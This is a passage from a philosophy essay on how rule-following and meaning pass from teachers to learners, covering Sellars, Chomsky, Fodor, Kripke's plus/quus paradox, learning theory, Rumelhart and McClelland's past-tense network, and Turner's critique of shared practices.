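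This completes the cycle of reproduction and also answers the regress. The child learns the metalanguage after the language or alongside it, whereas step 4 placed it before, and learns it in the same way as the rest. Speakers who have completed the cycle can even set new standards and change the language, as Sellars noted in the 1974 paper, so his account doesn't require each generation to copy the last perfectly.

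Sellars set a high standard for completing the cycle. On his view, O'Shea explains, someone who says "this is red" expresses knowledge only if she has at least an implicit grasp of her own reliability in such circumstances. Brandom allows another person to vouch for her reliability instead. So for Sellars, a three-year-old who is never wrong about red does not yet know that the apple is red, though for Brandom she might.

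Every trainer in the cycle was once a learner, which raises the question of who trained the first trainers. If understanding a rule always required earlier training by someone who understood it, the regress of languages would become a regress of generations with no first trainer, but human beings have not always existed.

The bees suggest an answer, since the dance does not explain why the first dancers moved as they did. Suppose that in a group of early humans, a certain cry at the sight of a leopard helped everyone survive. False alarms annoyed the adults, who cuffed any child that raised one. The adults were reinforcing a pattern without thinking about it, and children raised this way would cry out at leopards and, as adults, get angry at false alarms too. The cycle could begin this way without anyone understanding a rule, and words for "right" and "wrong" could come later.

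This accounts for the first corrections, but a cuff given in annoyance is not yet a judgement that the cry was incorrect. Sellars seems to have doubted that the change was gradual. In *Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man* (1962), he described the passage from pre-conceptual behaviour to conceptual thinking as a jump to something irreducibly new. He may have been right that concepts come in groups, since nobody could have the concept "incorrect" without "correct". But that suggests that several abilities had to develop together, which they could still have done slowly.

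### Chomsky's objection

In 1954 Sellars expected that theories of stimulus, response and reinforcement could explain how people learn patterns. In 1959 Noam Chomsky attacked such theories in a review of *Verbal Behavior*, in which the psychologist B. F. Skinner applied ideas from animal experiments to human speech.

Chomsky argued that Skinner's terms lost their exact meaning outside the laboratory. If someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", Skinner would attribute the response to some subtle property of the painting. If the person had instead said it was hanging too low or clashed with the wallpaper, Skinner would have had to name a different property. A psychologist who can identify the stimulus only after hearing the response cannot use the stimulus to predict the response. "Reinforcement" became equally loose, because Skinner let it cover even rewards that the speaker only imagined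 or hoped for.

Chomsky also denied that children need adults to carefully reward the right responses. A young child of immigrants may pick up the local language from other children in the street, very quickly and without a foreign accent, while the parents work hard at it and never master its finer points. Speakers also understand sentences they have never met before, which a history of rewards for particular sentences does not explain. Chomsky concluded that children must be born with a considerable ability to process what they hear and form hypotheses about it.

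The children in the street are a hard case for Sellars because, unlike the clock's keeper, they are not trying to produce the correct result, which here is the newcomer's correct speech. But they laugh at odd phrases, and they don't pass the ball when they can't understand who wants it. Even if the newcomer only listened, he would speak as he does because the others speak that way, and in another street he would have learned to speak differently. His speech would still depend on the community's pattern without his intending the pattern. Sellars could therefore give up the law of effect and allow any process that creates this dependence. He would have to change his 1974 definition, which mentions reinforcement, but he could keep his answer to the regress.

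Peter Olen argues that Sellars's account of meaning succeeds or fails with behaviourism. Olen also calls Sellars's conception of behaviourism "niche", and it does differ from Skinner's. Sellars's account depends on the claim that the roles of words exist in patterns of behaviour. That claim concerns what speakers have learned, while Chomsky's examples of the painting and the street are mainly evidence against a theory of how they learn it. Someone could accept everything Chomsky wrote about rewards and still think that "red" means what it does because of how people use it.

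Chomsky's proposal is a bigger problem for Sellars than Chomsky's criticisms are. If children are born with the same grammatical tendencies, part of their agreement with their elders comes from a bias both generations share, not from training. The cycle of trainers and learners can explain why a child in Leeds says "red" and a child in Leipzig says "rot", but it may not explain why neither child tries a strange way of forming questions that fits every question they have heard.

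### Fodor's inner language

Jerry Fodor started from an argument very like Sellars's and reached the opposite conclusion. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), he held that people learn a word by forming and testing a hypothesis about what it applies to. A child who learns "slab" must at some point consider something like "a thing is a slab if and only if it is a flat stone", and so must already be able to represent flat stones. The child has no public language yet, so the hypothesis must belong to an inner one, and this inner language must be able to express everything the child will learn to say.

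Fodor avoided a regress by holding that the inner language is innate, so nobody has to learn it. He compared it to a computer's machine language, which the computer is built to use and into which it translates programs in other languages. Sellars and Fodor could agree that if learning a first language meant grasping its rules, the learner would need an earlier language. Sellars inferred that beginners learn in some other way, and Fodor that they have the earlier language. In effect, Fodor revived Metaphysicus's suggestion, with symbols in the brain in place of wordless awareness. He also defended Augustine, whom Wittgenstein had criticised for describing the child as if it could already think but not yet speak.

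A serious drawback of this view is that, on Fodor's argument, nobody can learn a concept that the inner language cannot already express, so any concept that people cannot build out of simpler ones must be innate. An inner language also would not fully explain why learners come to agree, since two newcomers who could both state all four hypotheses about the word for pots might still prefer different ones.

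Hayley Clatterbuck and Hunter Gentry reply to Fodor in *Learning Incommensurate Concepts* (2025) by denying that all learning is hypothesis testing. They describe processes that change the space of features in which a learner compares things, so that different things come to seem similar. The learner can then form concepts around the new similarities.

Suppose a newcomer at first compares pots by height and width separately. To her, a pot 30 centimetres high and 10 wide seems much more like one that is 30 by 14 than one that is 15 by 5. After many corrections, she comes to compare pots by their height in proportion to their width. The first pot now seems most like the 15 by 5 pot, since both are three times as high as they are wide. She can learn a word for slender pots without ever having considered a hypothesis about proportions.

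Fodor could answer that the newcomer could already express proportion, since it is definable from height, width and division. But the fact that someone else can define proportion in those terms does not show that she had a way of representing it before the change. If Fodor replies that she had the concept because she was able to acquire it, his claim that she had it all along adds nothing to the observation that she could learn it. Clatterbuck and Gentry's reply is therefore a good argument against the need for an inner word for every learnable concept. But it does not guarantee that learners will agree, since a second newcomer who practised on different pots might come to compare them by the curve of the neck.

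## Kripke's sceptic and the appeal to the community (1982 onwards)

Sellars and Fodor disagreed about how a child comes to mean something definite by a word, but neither doubted that adults do. The American philosopher Saul Kripke raised that doubt in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, dates an earlier version to 1981. Kripke took his problem from the paradox in §201 of the *Investigations*, and said he was presenting Wittgenstein's argument as it had struck him, probably in terms that Wittgenstein would not always have approved. If the argument succeeds, nothing about a learner's training could make it true that the learner had acquired one rule and not another.

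### Plus and quus

Suppose a woman has added many pairs of numbers, but never a number as large as 57. (Everyone has some such limit, because the numbers go on for ever and people do not.) Someone now asks her for 68 + 57, and she works it out and says 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5. He suggests that in the past she used "plus" and "+" for a different function, called quus, which Kripke wrote as ⊕:

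- *x* ⊕ *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57
- *x* ⊕ *y* = 5 otherwise

Plus and quus both give 50 for 20 and 30, and 112 for 56 and 56. They differ only when at least one of the numbers is 57 or more, so all her past answers fit quus as well as plus. If she meant quus and wants to keep using "+" as she always has, she should answer 5. She cannot reply that she once told herself to say 125 here, because she had never considered the case. Kripke admits, in a passage that Sider reproduces in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, "In the past I gave myself only a finite number of examples".

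The sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* distinguishes this arithmetical sense in which "125" is correct from a metalinguistic one, in which it is correct because the speaker's "+" stands for addition. The sceptic disputes only the metalinguistic sense. He also grants that the speaker remembers perfectly everything she has ever done or thought. He argues that if she still cannot find a fact that made her mean plus, there was no such fact.

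Kripke thought the suggestion was wild and no doubt false, but that if it is false, some fact must make it false. Such a fact has to meet two conditions:

1. It must be what her meaning plus, and not quus, consists in.
2. It must show how she is justified in answering 125. In some sense it must already contain directions for what she should do in each new case, since otherwise her answer is a leap in the dark.

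The speaker may cite any fact about her behaviour or her mind. The sceptic asks about the past only so that the two of them can keep using words while they argue. If nothing made it true that she meant plus yesterday, nothing makes it true today, and the same goes for "green", "table" and every other word. Kripke called the conclusion that nobody means anything by any word "insane and intolerable". The conclusion also undermines itself, since the sceptic needs meaningful words to state it.

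### Why training and dispositions fall short

She might say that she learned a general method at school, which covers numbers she had not come across. To add *x* and *y*, she counts out *x* marbles and *y* marbles, pushes the heaps together and counts the lot. The sceptic replies that perhaps by "count" she meant "quount". To quount a heap is to count it in the usual way, unless someone made it by joining two heaps, one of which had 57 or more marbles. In that case, the answer is 5. If she explains "count" in other words, he can reinterpret those too, which is Wittgenstein's regress of interpretations again. Kripke also considered whether a mental image or a distinctive feeling of meaning plus could fix what she meant, but she could apply an image in more than one way, and it is hard to see how a feeling could settle what 68 + 57 is.

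Dispositions look more promising, because they cover cases that never come up. According to dispositionalism, to mean addition by "+" is to be disposed to give the sum when asked. If this were right, training could explain how people learn to follow rules, since it gives them dispositions and meaning would consist of nothing more. It would also rule out the possibility that the woman meant quus, as Kripke first defined it, because she was disposed to say 125 even before anyone asked.

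Kripke raised three objections to the view that a speaker's dispositions determine which function she means by "plus". One is that her dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before hearing the whole question, so she has no disposition to give their sum. The sceptic can therefore propose a new function, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls skaddition. It agrees with addition for all numbers small enough for her to be disposed to add, and gives 5 for the rest, so every answer she would ever give fits both functions.

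People are also disposed to make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Smith, who regularly forgets to carry and so answers 28 for 19 + 19. We would naturally say that she means addition and gets it wrong. But if she means whichever function fits her dispositions, she means something like "add without carrying", for which 28 is the right answer. On this view, a mistake that someone makes regularly counts as correctly following a different rule.

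Kripke thought nearly all his other objections came down to the remaining one. Suppose the woman did mean addition. She *should* then say 125 if she intends to keep to what she meant, but it does not follow that she *will*, since she may be tired or careless. Dispositions concern what she would say, and nobody could work out from a complete list of them what she ought to say.

These objections also apply to her training. Her lessons were finite, they could have left her with bad habits, and causing her to say 125 did not make that answer correct.

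### Replies on behalf of dispositions

The dispositionalist's simplest answer to the finitude objection is that a speaker would also give the sum of enormous numbers if she had a bigger brain and lived long enough. Kripke replied that nobody knows what she would do then. Extra brain matter might drive her mad, or lead her to answer by a quus-like rule. The dispositionalist can stipulate that she keeps her intentions about "+" and succeeds in carrying them out, but what she intends by "+" is the question at issue.

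Simon Blackburn pointed out that ordinary dispositions are infinite too, and that this raises no problem. A fragile glass could break at endlessly many places and times. It would break if struck near Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before anyone could get it there. Paul Boghossian answered that the glass could be exactly the same here and near Alpha Centauri, whereas a person adding the longest numbers might need a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, and nobody takes that to show that she has the potential to be world champion. Boghossian's contrast is a convincing objection to the claim that she *now* has a disposition to add those numbers.

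Jared Warren (2020), quoted in Lane's *Semantic Dispositionalism and the Rule-Following Paradox*, proposed a way round this by counting composite dispositions, which are specified in terms of single ones. Column addition shows the idea's appeal, since anyone who can add two digits, carry, and move one column to the left has every disposition that a long sum requires, and lacks only time. But the sceptic can redescribe the steps as he redescribed the sums. The person adding has no disposition to take the step in column 10^20, so everything she would do also fits a procedure that stops carrying after some column she cannot reach. Chaining the steps gives addition only if taking the same step again is the privileged way to continue.

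To answer the error objection, Warren considers only how a speaker is stably disposed to answer in the great majority of normal situations, when she is clear-headed and not, for instance, drunk or exhausted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes the objection that a speaker could have this disposition and yet mean some quus-like function, in which case her usual answers would be mistakes. This objection seems to ask too much. Someone who identifies heat with the motion of molecules does not have to rule out separately that a thing could be cold while its molecules move. Warren similarly identifies meaning plus with having the disposition, so on his account the supposed case is impossible.

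Smith is a harder case for the dispositionalist, because she forgets to carry even when sober and rested. He could point to her disposition to take back "28" after counting out two heaps of 19 beans. But other people would stick to a wrong answer, or give up a correct one when a confident friend told them it was wrong. The dispositionalist is tempted to say that the corrections that matter are "the ones that lead to the sum", but that makes his account circular. Lane describes this as a choice between two dangers. Either the theory counts all of a speaker's dispositions, including the disposition of Lane's character Gertrude to sneeze at the sound of "57", or it excludes the unwanted ones by mentioning the correct answer.

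Lane himself thinks dispositionalism fails sooner than this. A disposition to answer "125" is a disposition to give the same response on different occasions, and he asks what makes two responses the same. Wittgenstein had noticed that this question arises even for the series 2, 2, 2, where a pupil must know what counts as writing the same figure again. Lane concludes that the dispositionalist solves the paradox for meanings only by assuming it is already solved for signs. But a chemist also counts two flames as the same green without first answering Wittgenstein, and applying Lane's standard to her would rule out explanations in every science, so a dispositionalist may reasonably ask to take the sameness of responses for granted too.

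David Lewis suggested in 1983 that facts about the world help determine whether someone means plus or quus. He thought that some properties are more natural than others, and that people's words stand for the most natural candidates that fit their use. Someone who adds does the same thing with large numbers as with small ones, whereas someone who quadds does something different once a number reaches 57. That makes quus less natural, and so harder to mean. If Lewis is right, simplicity does not depend entirely on the language a person uses to describe the options. Boghossian doubted that any one notion of naturalness covers both properties of physical things and mathematical functions. Kripke had also objected to a similar appeal to simplicity. He argued that the woman knows directly what she means, and does not work it out by comparing theories of her past behaviour. Lewis's proposal also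 does little to explain reproduction on its own, because even if plus is the more natural function, newcomers will settle on it only if they are built to favour natural functions.

Anandi Hattiangadi, Glüer and Wikforss reject Kripke's claim about "should", denying that meaning by itself puts anyone under an obligation. If "salt" means salt, someone who calls sugar "salt" says something false, but a spy who does so to mislead the enemy may be doing what she ought to do. Lane adds that a speaker who wants to be understood has an ordinary practical reason to be consistent. These replies seem right, and they weaken the objection that Kripke cared about most. They don't answer the other two objections, because a philosopher who gives up obligations must still say what makes "125" correct and "5" incorrect.

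If a whole generation came to mean skaddition where its parents had meant addition, the newcomers would still act like their elders. No test could reveal the change, and even a complete theory of how they learned would not determine which of the two rules they meant.

### How Kripke's teacher judges a pupil

Kripke thought none of these replies worked. He distinguished a *straight* solution, which would find the fact the sceptic demands, from a *sceptical* solution, which admits there is no such fact and argues that people never needed one. He attributed a sceptical solution to Wittgenstein. Kripke asked when people may properly say "Jones means addition by 'plus'" and what use there is in saying it, rather than what would make it true.

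On Kripke's account, the community may say that Jones is following the rule if his answers agree with theirs in enough cases, especially the simple ones, and if his wrong answers are not often bizarre. His mistakes should look like slips in the procedure that everyone else uses.

A teacher applying this test to a child might start with sums like 2 + 3 and 4 + 4, and not say that he can add until he gets nearly all of them right. She then moves on to larger numbers. If he gives 28 for 19 + 19, she sees that he forgot to carry and corrects him, but still regards him as learning to add. If he gives 5 for 68 + 57 and insists that this is how he has always done it, she concludes that he has not learned addition, however good his earlier marks. If nothing like that happens, she eventually says that he has mastered it. Throughout, she compares his answers with the ones she is inclined to give herself,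 rather than looking for a fact about what he means. Her colleagues would correct her if her own answers were odd.

Saying that someone can add is useful because it tells other people whom they can rely on. Kripke's example is a grocer who receives a slip marked "five red apples" and hands over an apple for each numeral as he counts to five. A customer can deal with this grocer but not with one who stops at some quus-like point.

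The test mentions other people, so nobody can apply it to a person considered alone. Kripke held that for someone isolated since birth, whatever seems right is right. This made him the best-known source of a community view, on which following a rule consists at least partly in agreement with, or correction by, other people. He claimed only that people may say that someone means plus when that person's answers agree with theirs. He did not claim that "plus" *means* whatever function fits most people's dispositions, which would have been another straight solution.

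All this depends on people agreeing in their answers. If children gave all sorts of answers to 68 + 57 after the usual lessons, teachers could never say that a pupil had mastered addition. Kripke could not explain the agreement by saying that everyone has grasped the same rule, because he had conceded that there is no fact about which rule anyone has grasped. He treated the agreement as a brute fact about human beings, but an account of reproduction has to explain it. Kripke's account starts with a child who already answers 125, and does not explain how the child got there from lessons that may have covered only much smaller numbers.

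The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes further and reads Kripke as holding that there can be no explanation of why people agree. His argument does not support so strong a claim. A psychologist can attribute the children's agreement to similar lessons and a shared inductive bias without mentioning any fact about what they mean, so the sceptic has nothing to object to. The agreement is brute only in the sense that shared meaning does not explain it. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) make a similar distinction in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, observing that a community's practice of correction fixes which continuation counts as correct but does not show what capacity produces it.

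Several philosophers think that Kripke's solution is incoherent, for a reason that Boghossian pressed. The sentence "This child has mastered addition" also has conditions for correct use. The condition might be that a child's answers agree with the teachers' answers, or that they agree until the year 2100 and disagree after that. Everything that teachers have done so far fits both conditions. If no fact makes the ordinary condition the one that governs their words, Kripke has not stated when they may say that a child can add. He could consistently reply that people simply agree about this too, but that reply relies on the reader to take "agree" in the usual way. So his account can describe a practice to people who already understand it, but it does not show how meaning could come from something that has no meaning.

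### McDowell's objection

John McDowell argued in 1984 that Kripke had accepted a paradox that Wittgenstein rejected. The sceptic reinterprets every fact the woman offers, which works only if each fact is like a sign, which means nothing until someone interprets it. McDowell thought it was a mistake to assume that whatever is in a person's mind needs an interpretation before it can sort things into those that accord with it and those that do not. On his reading, Wittgenstein presents the paradox in §201 as resting on this misunderstanding. If the woman's understanding of "+" is not a further sign, the sceptic has nothing to reinterpret, and McDowell therefore saw no need for a sceptical solution.

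Kripke briefly considered the idea that meaning addition is a basic state that nobody can explain in other terms, but he called it desperate. He could not see how a state of a finite mind could cover endlessly many sums that the person has never thought about. McDowell's diagnosis weakens this objection. The state seems mysterious partly because Kripke pictures it as a set of instructions that the person would somehow have to consult.

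Even so, someone can ask what makes 125 correct rather than 5 without supposing that she consults anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point against Barry Stroud, who, like McDowell, wanted to dissolve the problem. McDowell removes one reason for thinking there could be no fact about what she means, but he does not say what the fact consists in. He thinks the wish for an answer in more basic terms is part of the confusion.

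Alexander Miller, who builds on McDowell, says that training in a practice of following such rules enables people to follow a rule without interpreting it. But "training" and "practice" here already involve meaning, and Miller doesn't think philosophy can explain them further. On this account, a newcomer becomes a rule-follower because rule-followers train her in following rules. That is surely true, but it doesn't resolve Luntley's dilemma about beginners.

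### Finite communities

Blackburn doubted that a community has anything that a single person lacks. If one person's dispositions are too few to separate addition from skaddition, so are those of a whole town, or of everyone who will ever live. Some numbers are too large for any human being to add, and the sceptic can define skaddition so that it differs from addition only for those numbers.

Blackburn said the same about mistakes. If whatever seems right to a solitary person is right, then whatever seems right to a community is right too, since both lack an outside standard. A solitary person can also check himself to some extent. A castaway who keeps a tally of the days can compare today's marks with last month's and find that he has gone wrong. G. P. Baker and P. M. S. Hacker similarly argued that a practice requires regular action on many occasions but does not require many people.

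The point about finitude is decisive against anyone who says that "plus" means the function that fits the *community's* dispositions. It is weaker against Kripke, because he had already conceded that nothing, including agreement, picks out addition over skaddition. But once he has conceded this, it is unclear why agreement among many people should be better than one person's consistency over time, since both are checks that might fail to turn up an error.

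Other people can often check a speaker's answers better than the speaker can, because they are less likely to repeat the speaker's slips. This advantage disappears when everyone shares the same bias. Ten elders who all forget to carry will agree that 19 + 19 is 28, and they will "correct" a child who says 38. On Kripke's account, they may properly say that the child has not mastered what they call "addition". That is acceptable if they are computing a different function, but if they are doing ordinary addition badly, Kripke needs a wider community to judge them wrong.

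### Learning in the limit

The sceptic relies on the fact that many functions fit any finite list of sums. Part of learning theory deals with this situation, so a theorem may seem able to answer him. Suppose a learner meets examples one at a time, and after each one names a hypothesis that fits everything so far. The learner succeeds *in the limit* if it eventually names the true hypothesis and never changes it afterwards. It need not know when this has happened.

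A class of four hypotheses might contain plus and three functions like quus. Each of the three gives the sum when both numbers are below its own threshold, and 5 otherwise.

| Hypothesis | 68 + 57 | 150 + 20 | 2,000 + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| plus | 125 | 170 | 2,001 |
| quus with threshold 57 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| quus with threshold 100 | 125 | 5 | 5 |
| quus with threshold 1,000 | 125 | 170 | 5 |

Suppose the teacher's answers follow plus. Lessons with numbers below 57 rule out none of the hypotheses. The answer 125 for 68 + 57 rules out the threshold of 57, 170 for 150 + 20 rules out 100, and 2,001 for 2,000 + 1 rules out 1,000. As long as every pair of numbers eventually comes up, the learner ends with plus, whichever hypothesis it named first.

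The candidates can also include a quus-like function for every threshold, 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. If the largest number in the lessons so far is 5,000, every threshold above 5,000 still fits, and however long the lessons last, every threshold above the largest number used will fit. A learner can still succeed by naming plus until it meets an answer that is not the sum. If the teacher's function is plus, this learner is right from the start. If the teacher's function has a threshold of 300, the learner will eventually meet an example such as 400 + 7 = 5. It then drops plus and has only the thresholds from 1 to 400 left to consider, and further examples will settle which is right.

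A different learner, with the same class of hypotheses and the same lessons, might always name the lowest threshold that fits the examples. If the teacher's function is plus, this learner never reaches it. After lessons with numbers up to 5,000, it names the threshold 5,001 and would answer "5" when asked for 6,000 + 1. After each new lesson it moves to a higher threshold, and its hypothesis always fits every example it has seen. The two learners differ only in which hypotheses they try first, so their order of preference is an inductive bias that matters even after the class is fixed.

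Barman and colleagues consider whether learning in the limit answers Kripke. They cite a 1986 result by Daniel Osherson and Scott Weinstein that a learner can reach the truth about a universal statement by changing its hypothesis at most once. The learner assumes that the statement is true and gives it up at the first counterexample, which is how the successful learner treats "the answer is always the sum". They also report that this kind of learning fails if the examples lead the learner to give about the same probability to any two cases outside their range.

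They conclude that none of this meets the sceptic's demand. The proofs assume that words keep a constant meaning as the learner considers larger and larger ranges of cases, and the sceptic denies that anything makes this so. He can ask what fixed the class of hypotheses. If a programmer wrote the list, she wrote "plus" at the top of it, and he will ask what made that word stand for addition and not skaddition. If the learner is a child, the class presumably comes from the child's brain. But to say that the child's class contains plus is to make a claim about dispositions, about how the child would respond to various courses of lessons. A child with skaddition in place of plus would respond to all of those lessons in the same way. And if a child's brain offered only ways of adding without carrying, the theory would describe just as well how that child learns, and nothing in it would indicate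 that anything had gone wrong.

Learning theory is better at explaining what causes children to agree. If children's brains never produce the quus hypothesis, or produce it only after plus has failed, then children taught only with numbers up to 56 will still all answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57. This would explain the agreement that Kripke left as a brute fact, provided that someone can show that children have such a bias. It would not explain what makes their shared answer correct. The theorems take the true hypothesis to be the function that the teacher's answers follow, but the teacher has also given only finitely many answers, which fit more than one function.

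## Neural networks and the denial that practices are passed on (1986 onwards)

Learning theory describes a learner as choosing from a list of hypotheses, and Fodor thought that children do much the same when they learn a word. In the mid-1980s the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland built a neural network that had no such list but still learned to form the past tense of most English verbs. Stephen Turner later drew on this kind of learning to argue that people who act alike may have nothing in common internally.

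### A network for the past tense

Children learning English often say "came" and "went" at first, later start to say "comed" and "goed", and eventually return to the correct forms. By the middle stage they know many regular verbs, and they can add "-ed" to verbs they have never heard in the past tense. In 1958 Jean Berko reported that children who accepted the made-up verb "rick" for an action tended to use "ricked" as its past tense. Many psychologists took the middle stage as evidence that children unconsciously acquire a rule.

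In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), Rumelhart and McClelland tried to reproduce these stages without giving the learner a rule. Their network had 460 input units for the sound of a verb's basic form and 460 output units for its past tense. Each unit stood for a combination of features in three neighbouring sounds, such as a vowel between two consonants of a certain type. Every input unit was connected to every output unit, and all 211,600 connections started with a strength of zero. An output unit added up the strengths of its connections from the active input units. The further this total rose above the unit's threshold, the more likely the unit was to switch on.

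After each attempt, the program compared the network's output with the correct past tense, one unit at a time. It changed nothing for a unit in the right state. If a unit was off when it should have been on, the program slightly strengthened its connections from the active input units and lowered its threshold. It did the opposite for a unit that was wrongly on.

Suppose the verb is "look", and a unit that stands for a final "t" sound is off when it should be on. The correction strengthens the connections to that unit from the features at the end of "look". "Walk" and "bake" share some of these features, so correcting one verb also affects the others. A new verb with a similar ending will tend to get a "t" as well.

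Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, going through the set ten times. Then they added 410 less common verbs, 334 of them regular, and went through all 420 another 190 times. When the new verbs were added, the network began to regularize irregular verbs it had previously got right. With more training it recovered, and by the end it made almost no errors on the 420.

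They then tested it on 86 verbs it had not been trained on, without adjusting any connections. For 60 of the 72 regular verbs, the correct past tense was among the network's strong responses, and for 48 of these it was the only one. For six verbs, all the strong responses were wrong, such as "typted" for "type" and "stepted" for "step". For another six, including "jump" and "pump", there was no strong response. Some correct answers appeared with strange alternatives, such as "membled" for "mailed" and "toureder" for "toured". The network also produced "wept" and "clung", though alongside "weeped" and "clinged".

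Rumelhart and McClelland pointed out that children make mistakes too. Berko's kindergarten and first-grade children gave the regular past tense for her made-up verbs only 51 per cent of the time. The network's one failure in six looks respectable by comparison, but the kind of failure also matters, and Rumelhart and McClelland admitted that people were unlikely to make errors such as "membled".

They compared the network to a honeycomb, whose regular structure arises because balls of wax press against one another. A rule can describe that structure, but the wax contains no statement of the rule. Similarly, the rule "add -ed" roughly describes what the network does but isn't written anywhere in its connections, so in Quine's terms the rule fits the network without guiding it.

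Rumelhart and McClelland went too far in concluding that for the past tense "there is no induction problem", on the grounds that a child does not have to work out the rules or even discover that there are any. The 420 verbs used in training were compatible with many ways of treating the 86 verbs the network had not been trained on, and it settled on one of them largely because of how it coded sounds. Rumelhart and McClelland chose a code in which similar verbs share features, and they noted that without such overlap the network would not generalize at all. Their design gave the network an inductive bias, which every learner needs in order to generalize.

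### The reply from Pinker and Prince

In *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince attacked the model in detail. They accepted that it was a striking demonstration but denied that it was an accurate model of children. They objected that it got a large proportion of the test verbs wrong and gave no past tense for some.

Other faults came from the network's design. It received only the sound of a verb, so it could not tell "ring" from "wring", whose past tenses are "rang" and "wrung". Speakers can tell them apart because they know them as two different words that sound the same.

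The network also could not represent some words, because its code recorded which groups of three sounds a word contained, but not their order or how often each occurred. If the code used letters instead, with # for the edge of a word, the groups in "banana" would be #ba, ban, ana, nan and na#. The made-up word "bananana" contains the same groups, so the network could not tell the two apart.

Pinker and Prince also objected that the model could easily learn rules found in no human language. If children could learn such rules as easily as real ones, it would be hard to explain why they so reliably end up with the rules of their elders. A model that learns both kinds equally well leaves out whatever leads children to learn the same rules.

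They also rejected its explanation of "comed" and "goed". In the network, these errors appeared when the trainers suddenly changed the mixture of verbs. Only 20 per cent of the first ten verbs were regular, compared with 80 per cent of the full set of 420. Rumelhart and McClelland conceded that this exaggerated the change in a child's experience, but argued that a young child's vocabulary does grow explosively at some point. But for the explanation to work, the child's vocabulary would have to become much more regular as well as larger.

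Pinker and Prince's most general point was that failing to see a rule in a network proves little. A computer that proves theorems runs a program containing the rules of logic, but nobody could easily find those rules in its circuit diagram. The program and the diagram both describe the machine exactly, at different levels. So networks might be how brains carry out rules. Rumelhart and McClelland needed the stronger claim that rules only approximately describe what the network does. The network's odd errors support that claim about the network but not about children, who don't make the same errors.

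The dispute continued for decades. McClelland and Patterson later argued that if children learned a rule, they would acquire it suddenly and apply it to every verb regardless of sound or meaning, whereas they actually acquire the regular past tense gradually and are sensitive to both. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) thought it unclear who had won, but said that the model's main ideas had spread through the study of language. The original network and the objections to its particular code are now of historical interest, but the network showed that a system can extend a pattern to many new cases without being given a rule or having any part that states one.

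### Turner's argument

If a network can form past tenses without a stored rule, two networks might produce the same past tenses through different connections. Turner made a similar point about people in *The Social Theory of Practices* (1994) and used cognitive science to extend it in *Brains/Practices/Relativism* (2002). Kilpinen's *The Habitual Conception of Action and Social Theory* quotes the later book on a common view of institutions, in which people carry the rules of their society in their heads just as they do the rules of grammar. Turner says that if speakers have no rules of grammar in their heads, this view loses the analogy that made it plausible.

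His argument can be set out in steps:

1. If a shared practice explains why people act alike, each of them must have what Turner calls "the same internal thing".
2. Nothing passes directly from one brain to another. Newcomers have only what they can see and hear, which includes other people's performances and reactions.
3. No two newcomers see and hear exactly the same things, or receive the same corrections.
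4. Training makes a newcomer's performance acceptable. It does not select one inner state from among those that would produce such a performance.
5. So newcomers can come to perform alike with different things inside them, and similar performances are no evidence that they have the same thing inside.
6. A process that did give everyone the same inner thing would have to be far more accurate than ordinary explicit teaching, which often goes wrong. Nobody knows of such a process.
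7. So there is no good reason to think that shared practices, in this sense, explain why people act alike.

A simplified version of Rumelhart and McClelland's learning procedure illustrates steps 3 to 5. In the clay pot example, the elders use handles to decide whether the word applies, and the pots made with handles are exactly those with a ring at the foot. Each newcomer has one output unit for the word, with connections from "handle" and "ring" that start at zero. The unit switches on if its active connections total more than 1.5. Whenever it stays off for a pot to which the word applies, every active connection grows by 1.

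Anna first sees pots standing in sand, which hides the rings. Ben first sees pots whose handles have broken off, though the elders still use the word for them. Cleo sees only whole pots.

| Newcomer | Strength from "handle" | Strength from "ring" | Total for a pot with both | Total for a pot with a handle and no ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Ben | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Cleo | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

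Anna and Ben each need two corrections to reach these strengths, and Cleo needs only one, because both of her connections grow at once. All three then apply the word to every whole pot with a handle and to no other whole pot. Further lessons with the village's whole pots change nothing, because none of the three learners makes a mistake on them. If a potter later makes a pot with a handle and no ring, Anna applies the word to it and the other two do not.

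Quine had made much the same point in 1960, when he compared speakers of a language to bushes trimmed into identical elephants. The gardener cuts off whatever sticks out and has no reason to rearrange the branches inside. Other speakers are like the gardener, since they can correct only what they can hear and see. *Mistakes* (Roth 2003) uses the image as an epigraph and also quotes Quine's remark that language learners depend entirely on cues available to everyone. Quine's elephants are identical on the outside, whereas Turner thinks that training makes even people's outward behaviour only roughly similar.

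Step 5 is right that similar performances do not prove inner sameness, but it is too strong to say they are no evidence of it. If Anna, Ben and Cleo had all applied the word to the pot with no ring, their agreement would have ruled out the strengths that Ben and Cleo actually have. The more varied the new cases on which people agree, the fewer inner differences remain possible. Turner's conclusion is most plausible for people who have agreed only on familiar cases.

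Kilpinen suggests, in reply to step 1, that people can carry on a tradition without having exactly the same presuppositions, provided that theirs are similar enough. Two cooks may remember a soup recipe slightly differently and still make it alike because both remember to soften the onions first. That seems a good explanation, and it does not require error-free transmission. Turner can fairly ask how anyone knows that the presuppositions are similar, but he can no longer reject the explanation just because teaching is imperfect.

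A shared inductive bias could also make learners similar inside without anything passing between them. Turner mentions a reviewer of his book who suggested that people are born with little search engines for finding the rules of their society. He replied that such a search would turn up many matches, which would vary with how the person framed it. This is underdetermination again, and it is less serious the stronger the bias is. If people can hardly help noticing handles, their searches will usually return the same answer. Neither Turner nor his reviewer can settle how strong the bias is without evidence about people.

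### Imitation, objects and rituals

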